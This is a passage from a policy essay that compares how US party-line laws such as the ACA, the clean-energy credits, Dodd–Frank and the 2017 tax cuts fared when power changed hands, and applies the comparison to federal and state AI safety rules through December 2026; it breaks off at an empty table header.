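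People with incomes above four times the poverty level lost all their federal help. They made up 7 percent of marketplace customers in 2025 but accounted for 48 percent of the fall in sign-ups. In California, the share of this group whose coverage ended rose from 12 to 27 percent, according to Covered California's *Many Californians Go Uninsured after Expiration of Federal Enhanced Tax Credits* (2026). Among poorer customers whom the state protected with its own subsidies, the share fell from 9 to 8 percent.

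New Mexico was the only state to replace the lost credits in full with its own money, and the only one where paid enrolment grew, rising 14 percent. Enrolment fell by about a third in Ohio and Oklahoma. In Texas it fell by only 4 percent, and KFF thinks a state rule requiring substantial silver loading may have helped. If so, silver loading, the response to Trump's 2017 decision on cost-sharing payments, was still protecting buyers in a Republican state nine years later.

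Even after the fall, the marketplaces had about 80 percent more paying customers than in early 2020, before the enhanced credits existed. The marketplaces still operate, but they offer many people less than they did in 2025. Some of the people who left have other insurance. In a KFF survey, 9 percent of people with marketplace coverage in 2025 said they had become uninsured in 2026.

### Fraud and the cancellation of 760,000 people's coverage

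The Trump administration attributes the fall in enrolment to its campaign against fraud. In *ACA Exchange Enrollment in 2026*, Nelson, Malani and colleagues set out the government's case. The enhanced credits made benchmark plans free for people with incomes up to 150% of the poverty level. Insurance brokers earn a commission on each customer, and people who owe no premium get no bill, so dishonest brokers could enrol people without their knowledge. The researchers estimate that 5.6 million enrolments in 2025 were improper, including those of people who misstated their income to get a free plan.

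Some of this fraud did happen. In 2025 the government cancelled coverage for 250,000 people whom brokers had enrolled without their consent. Nelson and colleagues found that 40 percent of the poorest silver-plan customers made no medical claims in 2024. The share was mostly below 25 percent in plans with even a small premium. This pattern is consistent with fraud, but free insurance also attracts healthy people who rarely see a doctor.

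The estimate of 5.6 million is much less certain. The researchers started with the growth in enrolment since 2019, subtracted the people they thought had switched from other coverage or had been uninsured, and treated the rest as improper. If the larger credits attracted more real customers than they assumed, the method counts the extra customers as improper too. They also credit the campaign with removing or blocking 2.9 million improper enrolments, the entire difference between the government's enrolment figures for 2025 and 2026. This implies that nobody left because of the price, which is hard to believe given the pattern in California and the growth in New Mexico. Sources inside the responsible agency also doubted the official explanation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *1 in 5 marketplace enrollees dropped their coverage in 2026* (2026).

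On August 31, 2026, the administration cancelled about 315,000 enrolments covering more than 760,000 people. It said that brokers had signed up some of these people improperly and that others did not exist. It expected to recover about $2.2 billion in subsidies. Appleby (2026), in *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans, Trump Administration Has Added Some*, reported that officials had since restored coverage to a small number of people whose plans they had wrongly cancelled. Supporters called the cancellations overdue. Critics feared that legitimate customers had lost coverage because they missed a letter or a phone call. The administration has published too little about its method to establish how many legitimate customers lost coverage. It was reviewing another 419,000 sign-ups that autumn.

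Insurers cooperated with the cancellations. In late October a dozen senators, led by Ron Wyden of Oregon and Bernie Sanders of Vermont, wrote to ten of them to ask why, and called the effort "potentially unlawful" (Appleby, 2026, *Big Win Sets Up Democrats To Intensify Probe of Trump's Obamacare Purge*). In their letter to Cigna, they accused the company of helping to remove qualified people without enough notice (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Senators Press for Answers on 760,000 Obamacare Terminations*). The insurers' association replied that its members supported affordable coverage and strong safeguards against fraud.

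The same association had defended the ACA in court in 2020. Insurers may have believed the government's evidence in 2026, but they also depend on the agency that runs HealthCare.gov and pays the subsidies, so refusing would have been risky. Companies that profit from a law have much more reason to fight its repeal than to challenge the officials they deal with every day.

### The 2026 election and Trump's veto

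Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. By the afternoon after the election, the Associated Press projected that they would have at least 237 of the 435 House seats and 54 Senate seats, according to The Nevada Independent's *Democrats' election rout is poised to dramatically reorder federal health policy* (2026).

Health care probably helped them. Before the election, voters told pollsters that its cost was one of their main concerns, and many Democrats made it central to their campaigns. But the usual midterm swing against the president's party also helped them, and the administration faced criticism over a war with Iran, mass deportations and contracting scandals. We cannot tell from the results alone how many votes the credits or the Medicaid cuts changed. Most of the Medicaid losses had not started, so voters were reacting at least partly to warnings about them.

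Democratic leaders want to restore the enhanced credits and reverse the Medicaid cuts. From January, Democrats will control the committees, so they can hold hearings and demand documents from insurers and the administration. With 54 senators, they could pass the credits through reconciliation. But Trump can veto the bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. On the projected numbers, an override would need 53 House Republicans and 13 Republican senators. Only 17 House Republicans and four Republican senators supported the three-year extension when it came to a vote.

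Trump may agree to a deal. He said after the election that he did not want to spend two years "vetoing everything", and Democrats can use the next spending bills to bargain with him. But Larry Levitt of KFF thinks full restoration is impossible while Trump is president. Reversing the cuts would be expensive, and Republicans campaigned on the 2025 Act as one of their main achievements. According to KFF's *Affordable Care Act*, benchmark premiums will rise by an average of 13 percent in 2027, and more insurers are leaving the marketplaces than joining them.

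In January 2016 Obama's veto protected the ACA from a Republican Congress. The 2025 cuts were also the work of a single party, and Trump's veto now protects them from a Democratic Congress. Without a deal or a very large Republican revolt, opponents cannot repeal the cuts before a new president takes office in January 2029.

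## How other party-line laws fared

The Act that cut Medicaid in July 2025 also ended many of the clean-energy subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act, a climate, tax and health law that Democrats passed in 2022 without any Republican votes. It extended the Republicans' own 2017 tax law and lowered the budget limit of a consumer agency that Democrats created through a 2010 law. These three earlier laws benefit very different groups, so comparing them with the ACA helps show which kinds of beneficiary protect a law.

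### Clean-energy money for Republican districts

The Inflation Reduction Act created or expanded 20 tax credits. They were available to power companies for new wind, solar and nuclear plants, to manufacturers for batteries and solar parts made in the United States, and to households for electric cars and home improvements. Congress did not have to approve money for them each year, and most were due to run into the early 2030s.

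Democrats designed the credits partly to win Republican defenders. Bharat Ramamurti, who worked on the policy in Biden's White House, said they had tied the programme to jobs and steered investment towards Republican areas to give it as many supporters as possible, according to Olorunnipa in *Biden's climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it*. Biden's climate adviser, Podesta (2024), said in *Remarks as Prepared for John Podesta IRA Two Year Anniversary Speech* that the law had staying power because Republicans knew their constituents were benefiting.

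Most of the investment went to Republican districts, as Democrats had wanted. E2, a business group that favours clean energy, counted 334 large projects that companies had announced by August 2024. Republican districts had about 60 percent of the projects and 85 percent of the investment. The investment share is rough because 30 percent of the announcements gave no investment figure. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) reports a similar share from a separate count, with $327 billion of $421 billion, or 78 percent, in Republican districts.

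Mihan and Fankhauser then tried to predict which House Republicans would resist repeal. They scored each member on investment in the district, competitiveness of the seat, and environmental voting record. They named 32 possible opponents of repeal, when three or four would have been enough to defeat a repeal bill. Fourteen of the 32 had already signed a letter asking the Speaker to keep the credits.

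In March 2025, 21 House Republicans again asked their leaders to preserve the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy tax credits, and 14 of them repeated the request in May. A week later, the House voted 215–214 to pass a bill that cancelled or phased out most of the credits. Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA* reported that none of the 14 voted no, though one missed the vote. Buddy Carter of Georgia, whose district had seven projects with 4,462 promised jobs, said the bill would carry out the agenda that Georgians had voted for.

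The final bill passed the House in July. Two Republicans voted against it, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, according to pv magazine. Fitzpatrick was the only one of the 32 possible opponents to vote no, and Mihan and Fankhauser's data showed no clean-energy investment in his district. Republicans represented 17 of the 20 districts due to gain most from the credit for manufacturers, and Olorunnipa reports that all 17 of them voted for Trump's bill.

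These members voted on tax cuts, border security and Medicaid as well as energy, so their votes do not show that they thought the credits were worthless. Some opponents of the credits also had a consistent objection. Ralph Norman of South Carolina, whose district had six projects, wanted full repeal because he did not think taxpayers should prop up any one industry.

Local investment helped Republican defenders of the credits win some concessions that delayed the repeal but did not stop it. The House version would have ended several credits for projects that did not begin construction within 60 days. A group of House Republicans who had just voted for it asked the Senate to soften this deadline, and the final Act gave wind and solar developers a year.

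### Why the new plants won so few defenders

Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley surveyed 5,026 adults in 2024 to find out whether the investments had changed public opinion (*Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, 2026). They asked whether people had seen a new clean-energy project in their community, and most respondents also rated how responsible various politicians were for such projects. They used postal codes to measure how far each person lived from the nearest project, and compared people within the same state, adjusting for differences such as income, party and the local workforce.

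People in the closest fifth were about six percentage points more likely than those in the farthest fifth to have noticed a project, but no more likely to say Biden was responsible. The study was large enough to rule out an effect of more than about seven points on whether people named Biden, but not a smaller one. Nationally, 49 percent held their governor responsible and 41 percent Biden, according to DeSmith in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*.

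Gazmararian and colleagues also collected public statements about 327 manufacturing projects. Governors commented on about two-thirds of them and the Biden administration on about half. Republican governors often promoted the projects but never credited Biden. Companies thanked everyone, but governors and local officials most often. Governors deserved some of the credit, because states had offered companies land, roads and tax breaks to attract the plants.

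The survey has some weaknesses. It asked who had brought clean energy to "your state", which may have favoured governors, and it did not single out people with jobs at the plants. A president's reputation may also be the wrong thing to measure. The ACA gained defenders who felt no loyalty to Democrats, and a Republican worker could defend a factory subsidy without crediting Biden. But the worker would have to know that the factory depended on a federal law and that Congress might repeal it.

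For the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up*, Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd interviewed local leaders and workers near two battery plants that Ford was sponsoring in Michigan and Kentucky. The Kentucky plant was supposed to create 5,000 jobs, or one for every 22 people in its county. Almost everyone interviewed valued the jobs, but most did not think the plants needed federal help. Local leaders believed that the money was already in place and that repeal would not affect them. In December 2025 Ford announced that it would move both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

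The exceptions were leaders of the construction and electrical unions, who understood the federal role well. One had trouble persuading his members that the Trump administration would end policies that helped them.

Support was harder to organise because many of the future factory workers had not yet been hired or moved to the area, while neighbours who disliked the construction already lived there and could vote. In August 2024, three candidates who campaigned against local officials' support for the Michigan plant won seats on the township board. Bergquist and Shepherd also compared counties that received clean-energy factories with similar counties that did not, and found no gain for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president in 2024.

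The credits for households were easier to see, but most paid out only once. In 2023, 487,990 people claimed an average of $6,709 for a new electric car, according to the Congressional Research Service. They lost nothing when Congress ended the credit, and few of the people who would have claimed it later knew that they would. Someone with subsidised insurance, by contrast, would lose money every month if the subsidy ended.

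Gazmararian thinks comparisons with the ACA were misplaced for a similar reason. In Heatmap's *Transcript* of a March 2026 podcast, he points out that people sign up for ACA insurance themselves on a government website, whereas the climate law's money reached communities through private companies. His interviewer, Robinson Meyer, adds that people defended the ACA mainly because it protected those with pre-existing conditions. Both points fit the evidence on how the climate law's supporters behaved, but they can't fully explain why 2017 and 2025 turned out differently, because the 2025 Act also made heavy cuts to Medicaid, which goes directly to individuals too.

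The way Republicans packaged the repeal probably mattered as much. In 2017 they voted on health care by itself, so senators could reject the bill without giving up the party's tax cuts. In 2025 a member who wanted to save a factory subsidy had to hold up the rest of the president's agenda too. Trump also attacked Republicans who resisted. Senator Thom Tillis, who had raised concerns about Medicaid and about energy projects in North Carolina, announced his retirement soon after Trump attacked him.

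An earlier vote suggests that local factories can influence Congress when less is at stake. In 2023 the House voted 221–201 to undo Biden's pause on new tariffs for some imported solar panels. Most Democrats opposed the measure, but 12 supported it, and in doing so they were not blocking anything else their party wanted. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate* found that each solar factory in a district made its representative more than twice as likely to vote for tariffs, and that this helped explain which Democrats broke with their party.

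Slow Boring's *The investment-led approach to climate only works if you actually do it* notes that the credits, unlike the ACA, provoked no mass protest movement like the Tea Party, and considers this a real achievement. But few people noticed the law, so there was little public campaign to save the credits, and energy was an afterthought even in the House debate on the bill. According to E2's *Report Clean Energy Jobs Benefitting Every State*, companies cancelled $34.8 billion of clean-energy projects in 2025, about three times as much as they newly announced.

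### Which parts of the climate law survived

The 2025 Act treated the credits very differently. The table draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025).

| Part of the 2022 law | After the 2025 Act |
|---|---|
| Electric car credits | Ended on September 30, 2025 |
| Main credits for home energy improvements | Ended after 2025 |
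| Credits for new wind and solar power | Only for projects that began construction by July 4, 2026, or produce power by the end of 2027 |
| Credits for other new clean power, such as nuclear and geothermal | Full credit for projects that begin construction before 2033 |
| Hydrogen credit | Deadline to begin construction moved from 2033 to 2028 |
| Credit for manufacturers | Kept with new limits that roughly halve its cost |
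| Clean fuel credit | Extended from 2027 to 2029, but lower for aviation fuel |
| Carbon capture credit | Kept, and about 40 percent higher for carbon that companies reuse |
| Medicare drug price negotiation | Kept |
| Minimum tax on large corporations | Kept, with relief for oil and gas drilling |

Republicans needed savings to help pay for their tax cuts, and cutting subsidies for wind, solar and electric cars offered the largest. Noah Kaufman, in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Assessing the Energy Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, adds that newer technologies such as advanced nuclear power are cheap to subsidise because companies have built so little of them. The economic case for helping them develop is also stronger. The Trump administration argues that wind and solar are mature enough to do without subsidies, and that too much intermittent power makes the grid less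 reliable.

Cost can't fully explain which credits survived. Congress could have saved about $25 billion over eight years by ending a credit for existing nuclear plants, but it kept the credit. It also spent more on carbon capture, which oil companies can use to extract more oil, and on fuels made from crops. The credits that survived mostly helped industries that Republicans already liked. Wind, solar and electric cars had become Democratic causes, and Trump campaigned against them.

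Corporate lobbying may explain why the manufacturing credit did better than the credits for car buyers. Gazmararian says carmakers seemed to work harder to save it. They had built or planned factories that relied on it, and unlike most voters, they employed people to follow Congress.

Medicare drug price negotiation survived for other reasons. Drug makers disliked it and had won a promise against it when the ACA passed, but ending it would have raised Medicare's costs and made medicines more expensive for older people. Trump could also take credit for the results. In January 2026 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, chose 15 more drugs for negotiation and presented the programme as part of the president's effort to lower prices (CMS, 2026). A law that imposes costs on a powerful industry can evidently survive a change of party if the new president wants its results.

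### A law that restrains banks

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 is closer to an AI safety law, because it regulates an industry and pays few people directly. Democrats passed it after the financial crisis with three Republican votes in each chamber. It made large banks hold more capital and undergo stress tests, and it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to police mortgages, credit cards and other loans. If the law prevents a crisis, the whole public benefits, but nobody can see that it did.

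Republicans had unified control in 2017 and 2018, and the House passed a bill to undo much of the Dodd-Frank Act. The bill did not pass the Senate, where it would have needed sixty votes. In 2018 Congress passed a narrower law with votes from 33 House Democrats and 17 members of the Senate Democratic caucus. It raised the size at which banks automatically face the strictest rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Supporters argued that mid-sized banks were paying to comply with rules meant for the largest banks, and that the failure of a mid-sized bank would not endanger the financial system.

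Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023, and the government protected all its depositors to stop a wider panic. The 2018 law was one cause, along with poor management and weak supervision. But the failure did not create enough pressure for Congress to restore the old threshold, even though it involved the kind of bank that Congress had chosen to regulate less.

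The consumer bureau has been harder to protect than the banking rules because its work depends on the officials who run it. Its designers tried to shield it from hostile Congresses by letting it draw money from the Federal Reserve instead of relying on yearly appropriations. Critics say this makes the bureau unaccountable to elected representatives. In 2025 Republicans used reconciliation to lower the cap on this funding from 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5 percent. Abolishing the bureau's powers would probably have needed sixty Senate votes.

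The Trump administration also tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff and halt its funding. A judge blocked the dismissals in March 2025. In June 2026 an appeals court refused to let a revised plan take effect immediately (Berry 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). The plan would cut the workforce by about two-thirds according to Reuters (2026, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*), or by around half of the remaining staff according to Law360 (*DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*). Law360 also reports that a lower-court judge must review the plan first. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled that the attempt to halt funding was unlawful and unconstitutional. Two other judges had already reached similar conclusions (Berry 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

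The statute has lasted much better than the enforcement it was supposed to provide. The bureau still exists, and court orders protect much of its staff and funding, but judges cannot easily make its leaders investigate companies or bring cases.

### The Republican tax cuts

Republicans passed the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act in December 2017 without a Democratic vote. It permanently cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent. It also lowered taxes for most households, but Republicans set those cuts to expire at the end of 2025 to limit the law's official cost and comply with the rules of reconciliation.

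Democrats gained unified control in January 2021 and could have raised the rates again through reconciliation. Biden wanted a corporate rate of 28 percent. But the Senate was split 50–50, and Kyrsten Sinema, then a Democrat from Arizona, would not support higher rates. Biden had also promised not to raise taxes on anyone earning less than $400,000, which ruled out reversing most of the household cuts. In 2022 Democrats settled for the minimum tax on large corporations and did not change the main rates.

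Democrats had the same kind of trouble with the tax law that Republicans had with the ACA in 2017. They had criticised it for years, but repealing it would have cost their own voters money, and one senator's opposition stopped a partial reversal. This supports the view that a narrow majority struggles to take back benefits, whichever party passed them.

The household cuts still needed renewal by the end of 2025, and by then Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency. They made the lower rates permanent and enlarged several benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). The maximum child tax credit rose from $2,000 to $2,200, and the amount a person can leave to heirs free of federal tax rose to $15 million.

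The ACA's enhanced credits expired the same year, when Democrats were out of power. A Democratic government might have kept many of the tax cuts because of Biden's promise, so Republicans had risked less by giving the cuts an end date than Democrats had with the credits.

The 2017 tax law limited the deduction for state and local taxes to $10,000, which hurt homeowners in high-tax states. Five House Republicans from New York, New Jersey and California threatened to vote against the 2025 bill unless their leaders raised the limit. The leaders raised it to $40,000, though it falls back to $10,000 in 2030. All five members had also signed the 2024 letter supporting the clean-energy credits, but they did not insist on keeping those in exchange for their votes.

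This is a useful comparison because the members, the bill and the president were the same. Homeowners who claim the deduction see the limit on their tax returns and know that Congress set it, but few people near a new factory could have named the tax credit that supported it. However, Trump had promised to relax the limit, so these members were defying him less directly than they would have been by defending the clean energy credits.

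### What four laws can support

| | ACA (2010) | Clean-energy credits (2022) | Dodd–Frank (2010) | Tax law (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gains** | People who need affordable insurance, hospitals, insurers | Energy companies, manufacturers, car buyers, workers | Borrowers, and anyone a financial crisis would hurt | Companies and most taxpayers, especially the rich |
| **How visibly** | Clear to many people with coverage, less so for the insurance rules | Plants visible, federal role obscure | Mostly invisible | Lower tax bills, clearest to companies and their accountants |
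| **How soon** | Main benefits after almost four years | Credits within months, many factories after several years | Rules over several years | Within weeks |
| **How funded** | Permanent funding for tax credits and open-ended Medicaid funding | Tax credits with no yearly vote | Bureau draws on the Federal Reserve up to a limit | Lower taxes, so no spending needed |
| **Sunset** | None on the original main benefits | Mostly in the 2030s | None | End of 2025 for household cuts, none for the corporate rate |
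| **What happened** | Survived repeal in 2017, large cuts in 2025 | Largely ended in 2025, with exceptions | Eased in 2018, bureau weakened from 2025 | Survived Democratic control, extended in 2025 |

Four laws are too few to measure how much each of these features matters. They also differ in too many ways, and a single Act in 2025 decided much of what happened to all of them. If party discipline was unusually strong that year, it would have affected the outcomes for all four laws.

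The cases are more useful for testing general claims, since one clear exception can show that a claim is too strong. The climate law shows that spending in the other party's districts is not enough to protect a law. Dodd–Frank shows that a law can go unrepealed for sixteen years without many people knowing they benefit from it, at least when repeal needs sixty Senate votes. The tax law shows that a sunset clause does not always end a law.

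It is harder to say whether direct benefits saved the ACA. The law's main benefits had been running for three and a half years when repeal failed in July 2017, and the climate law was almost three years old when Congress gutted it, so age explains little of the difference. People could far more easily recognise the ACA's benefits as something they could lose. But Republicans were also less disciplined in 2017 than in 2025, and they were voting on repeal by itself. Jesse Lee, a Democratic consultant, told Olorunnipa that Trump probably could not have passed the 2025 bill in his first term. If he is right, the ACA survived partly because of when Republicans tried to repeal it.

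## How AI rules have fared when power changed hands

Federal rules for advanced AI have been through one change of party in power, in January 2025. The evidence is limited because Congress had passed no AI safety law that the new government could try to undo. President Joe Biden's rules rested on an executive order and a small testing institute. Since he left office, states have passed their own laws on "frontier" models (the most capable ones), and opponents in Washington have tried to override those laws.

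### Biden's order and the AI Safety Institute

Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Its strictest provision, based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, required developers of very large models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to review what agencies had done under the order and undo whatever conflicted with his own policy.

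The reporting duty ended at once. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to require regular reports, but had not finished it. A finished regulation would have lasted longer, because an agency that wants to repeal one normally has to take public comments and give reasons that a court can review. But agencies kept their chief AI officers, and new guidance in April 2025 still required them to test AI systems before using them for high-impact purposes.

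The AI Safety Institute also survived, under another name. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 to test new models by agreement with their developers. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *The moratorium fight continues*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported the change at the time. The center's new mission put more weight on national security, foreign models and protecting American companies from foreign rules, but it kept testing American models under voluntary agreements. No statute protected the institute, so the administration could have closed it. It probably lasted because it placed no duties on anyone and the new government had a use for its tests, much as Trump had a use for Medicare's power to negotiate drug prices.

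An executive order is much weaker than a statute. It tells agencies how to use powers Congress has already given them, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Repealing a statute takes both chambers and the president, and usually sixty Senate votes. On January 20, 2017, Trump signed an order telling agencies to waive or delay parts of the ACA where the law allowed, but the ACA stayed in force. Eight years later, another executive order was enough to revoke Biden's AI order. That revocation is good evidence of what Republicans thought of Biden's rules in 2025, but it doesn't tell us much about what would happen to an AI statute.

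### The attempt to ban state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the bill that also cut Medicaid and the clean-energy credits. Supporters of such bans argue that developers can't work under fifty different sets of rules. Opposition built up only after the House voted. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said she had not known the ban was in the bill when she voted for it.

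The bill was going through reconciliation, so the ban also risked breaking the Byrd rule, which restricts non-budget provisions. Transformer reported that the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, which states could receive only if they didn't regulate AI. The Senate parliamentarian allowed a version of this to proceed. The limits on reconciliation therefore protect regulations less than they seem to, because opponents of a rule can sometimes make a grant conditional on dropping it, and pass that condition with a simple majority.

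The coalition against the ban was unusually broad. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* lists left-wing senators such as Ed Markey and Bernie Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives and the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other Republican governors wrote that they supported the bill but not a provision that took away their power to protect their citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the ban would undo a child-protection law her legislature had just passed. In the U.S. Senate, Republicans Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson also opposed the ban.

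Ted Cruz of Texas, who backed the ban, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have shortened it to five years and exempted some laws. The compromise failed after Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell then proposed removing the ban, and early on July 1, 2025, the Senate agreed, 99 to 1.

Senators agreed far less than that margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once he had lost, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Woolf that everyone had realised "the votes weren't there". The outcome depended on a few of the 53 Republican senators, just as the ACA's survival had depended on a few Republicans in 2017.

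Still, these defenders won, while the House Republicans who wanted to keep the clean-energy credits mostly lost their fight over the same bill. One reason is that dropping the ban took no money away from the tax cuts, and Hawley and Johnson could vote for the rest of the bill afterwards. The defenders also included people with power of their own to lose, such as governors, who could resent a federal ban on state laws without caring about AI risk. Many of the ban's opponents were thinking of children, chatbots and states' rights, so the vote is weak evidence of support for frontier safety rules in particular.

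Supporters of a ban failed again that autumn, when they tried to attach one to the annual defence bill. Trump instead signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. It set up a team in the Justice Department to sue states, and told officials to look for ways to withhold broadband money from states whose laws the officials considered burdensome. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so Trump's order had the same basic weakness as Biden's.

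### The state laws that remain

In October 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*, a paper from the think tank AEI, counted three states with frontier-AI laws: California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and its main duties begin in January 2027. Illinois legislators passed their bill in May 2026. The three laws mainly require published safety plans and reports of serious incidents.

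These duties are modest, partly by design. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how later state bills moved away from legal liability for harm and towards transparency. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus around safety plans that companies write, publish and follow. Opponents have less reason to fight laws that require little, but such laws also contain less that could be weakened.

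None of the three laws has faced a change of party in its own state. Democrats governed all three states when the laws passed and still do, so the hostility has come from the federal government, which has had no easy way to repeal them. California may now go further. In November 2026, a report commissioned by Newsom recommended giving the state the power to order emergency shutdowns and to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more capable successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work on this with the legislature from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

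### How a new issue becomes partisan

Whether a future AI law passes on party lines depends on how the parties come to see the subject. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied state legislators before most of them had firm positions on AI. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. They also examined the testimony and votes in four episodes in which states enacted AI rules between 2019 and 2022.

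About 65 percent of the legislators said it was better to start regulating AI right away than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Most in both parties, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans, called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But they disagreed about how to regulate it, with 67 percent of Democrats and only 38 percent of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building up the government's own AI expertise.

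From the survey and the four episodes, Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can set off a partisan split:

- **How sponsors define the problem.** An Idaho bill on software that helps judges decide who gets released before trial at first required proof that the software was free of bias. It met resistance, and it passed unanimously only after its sponsor cut it down to a demand for transparency.
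- **Which tools they choose.** In 2019 Illinois legislators from both parties agreed that employers must tell applicants when AI will assess their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against making employers report applicants' race.
- **Who turns up to argue.** In Colorado, insurers and chambers of commerce lined up against civil rights and consumer groups over AI in insurance pricing, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A facial recognition bill a year later had six academics testifying for it and few organised opponents, and it won Republican votes.
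- **Which older dispute the issue joins.** The insurance bill became part of a long argument about business regulation, while the facial recognition bill mixed policing with schools, which blurred the usual sides.

Industry sometimes favored more regulation. A trade group for bail insurers helped draft the Idaho bill because the software threatened the insurers' business.

Only about 2 percent of the legislators surveyed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The survey predates ChatGPT, and none of the four laws dealt with catastrophic risk. The researchers chose only laws that passed, so they could not see bills that partisanship had killed. Still, they usefully warn of a "pseudo-consensus" in which legislators may agree on notices and disclosure for opposite reasons, some hoping to build on them and others hoping to prevent anything stronger. If that is right,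 we can't infer from support for the current state laws who would vote for licences or compulsory audits.

### What voters think

Republicans and Democrats are about equally concerned about AI. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use. But 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with only 36 percent of Democrats. Part of that gap may reflect who was president. Jacobson and colleagues cite other research from 2025 that found the parties moving apart on how to govern AI.

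These figures predate the events of 2026, which made AI a much larger political issue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the November midterms in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But the question combined two subjects, and someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no view on safety testing.

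### The White House changes course

The Trump administration had also changed its position by then. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in what senior officials said and did after the announcement. They had spent the previous months dismissing such risks and concentrating on overriding state laws.

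On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. A new Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, sets the timetable. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

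The accord is legally weaker than Biden's order, which at least relied on a statute to require reports. A company that misses the deadline breaks only a promise, and the next president has no duty to continue the accord. Politically, it is more encouraging for supporters of AI rules. The president who ended Biden's reporting requirement was asking the same industry for outside audits twenty months later. This change was driven more by new capabilities and a summer of accidents, and no group of beneficiaries forced it. That suggests AI policy can move quickly in either direction as events change.

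### The bills in Congress

Congress has been slower. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have written CAISI into law and, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), preempted (overridden) state laws for three years.

Commentators disagreed about how far the preemption went. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the draft would leave recent state laws in place, while the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said it could displace all three state frontier laws. Bullock also considered the preemption sweeping. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the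 preemption.

The sponsors narrowed the bill by introducing its safety provisions separately on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The act would have required outside audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Obernolte said it would protect Americans and give developers clear rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The think tank FAI says it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, but generally left states free to regulate how people use AI.

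House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A Senate draft bill would have let the government block unsafe models and would also have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), groups ranging from the progressive Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked for binding federal standards that states could exceed.

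None of the three main proposals of December 2026 would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with the two earlier texts and draws largely on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main powers | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
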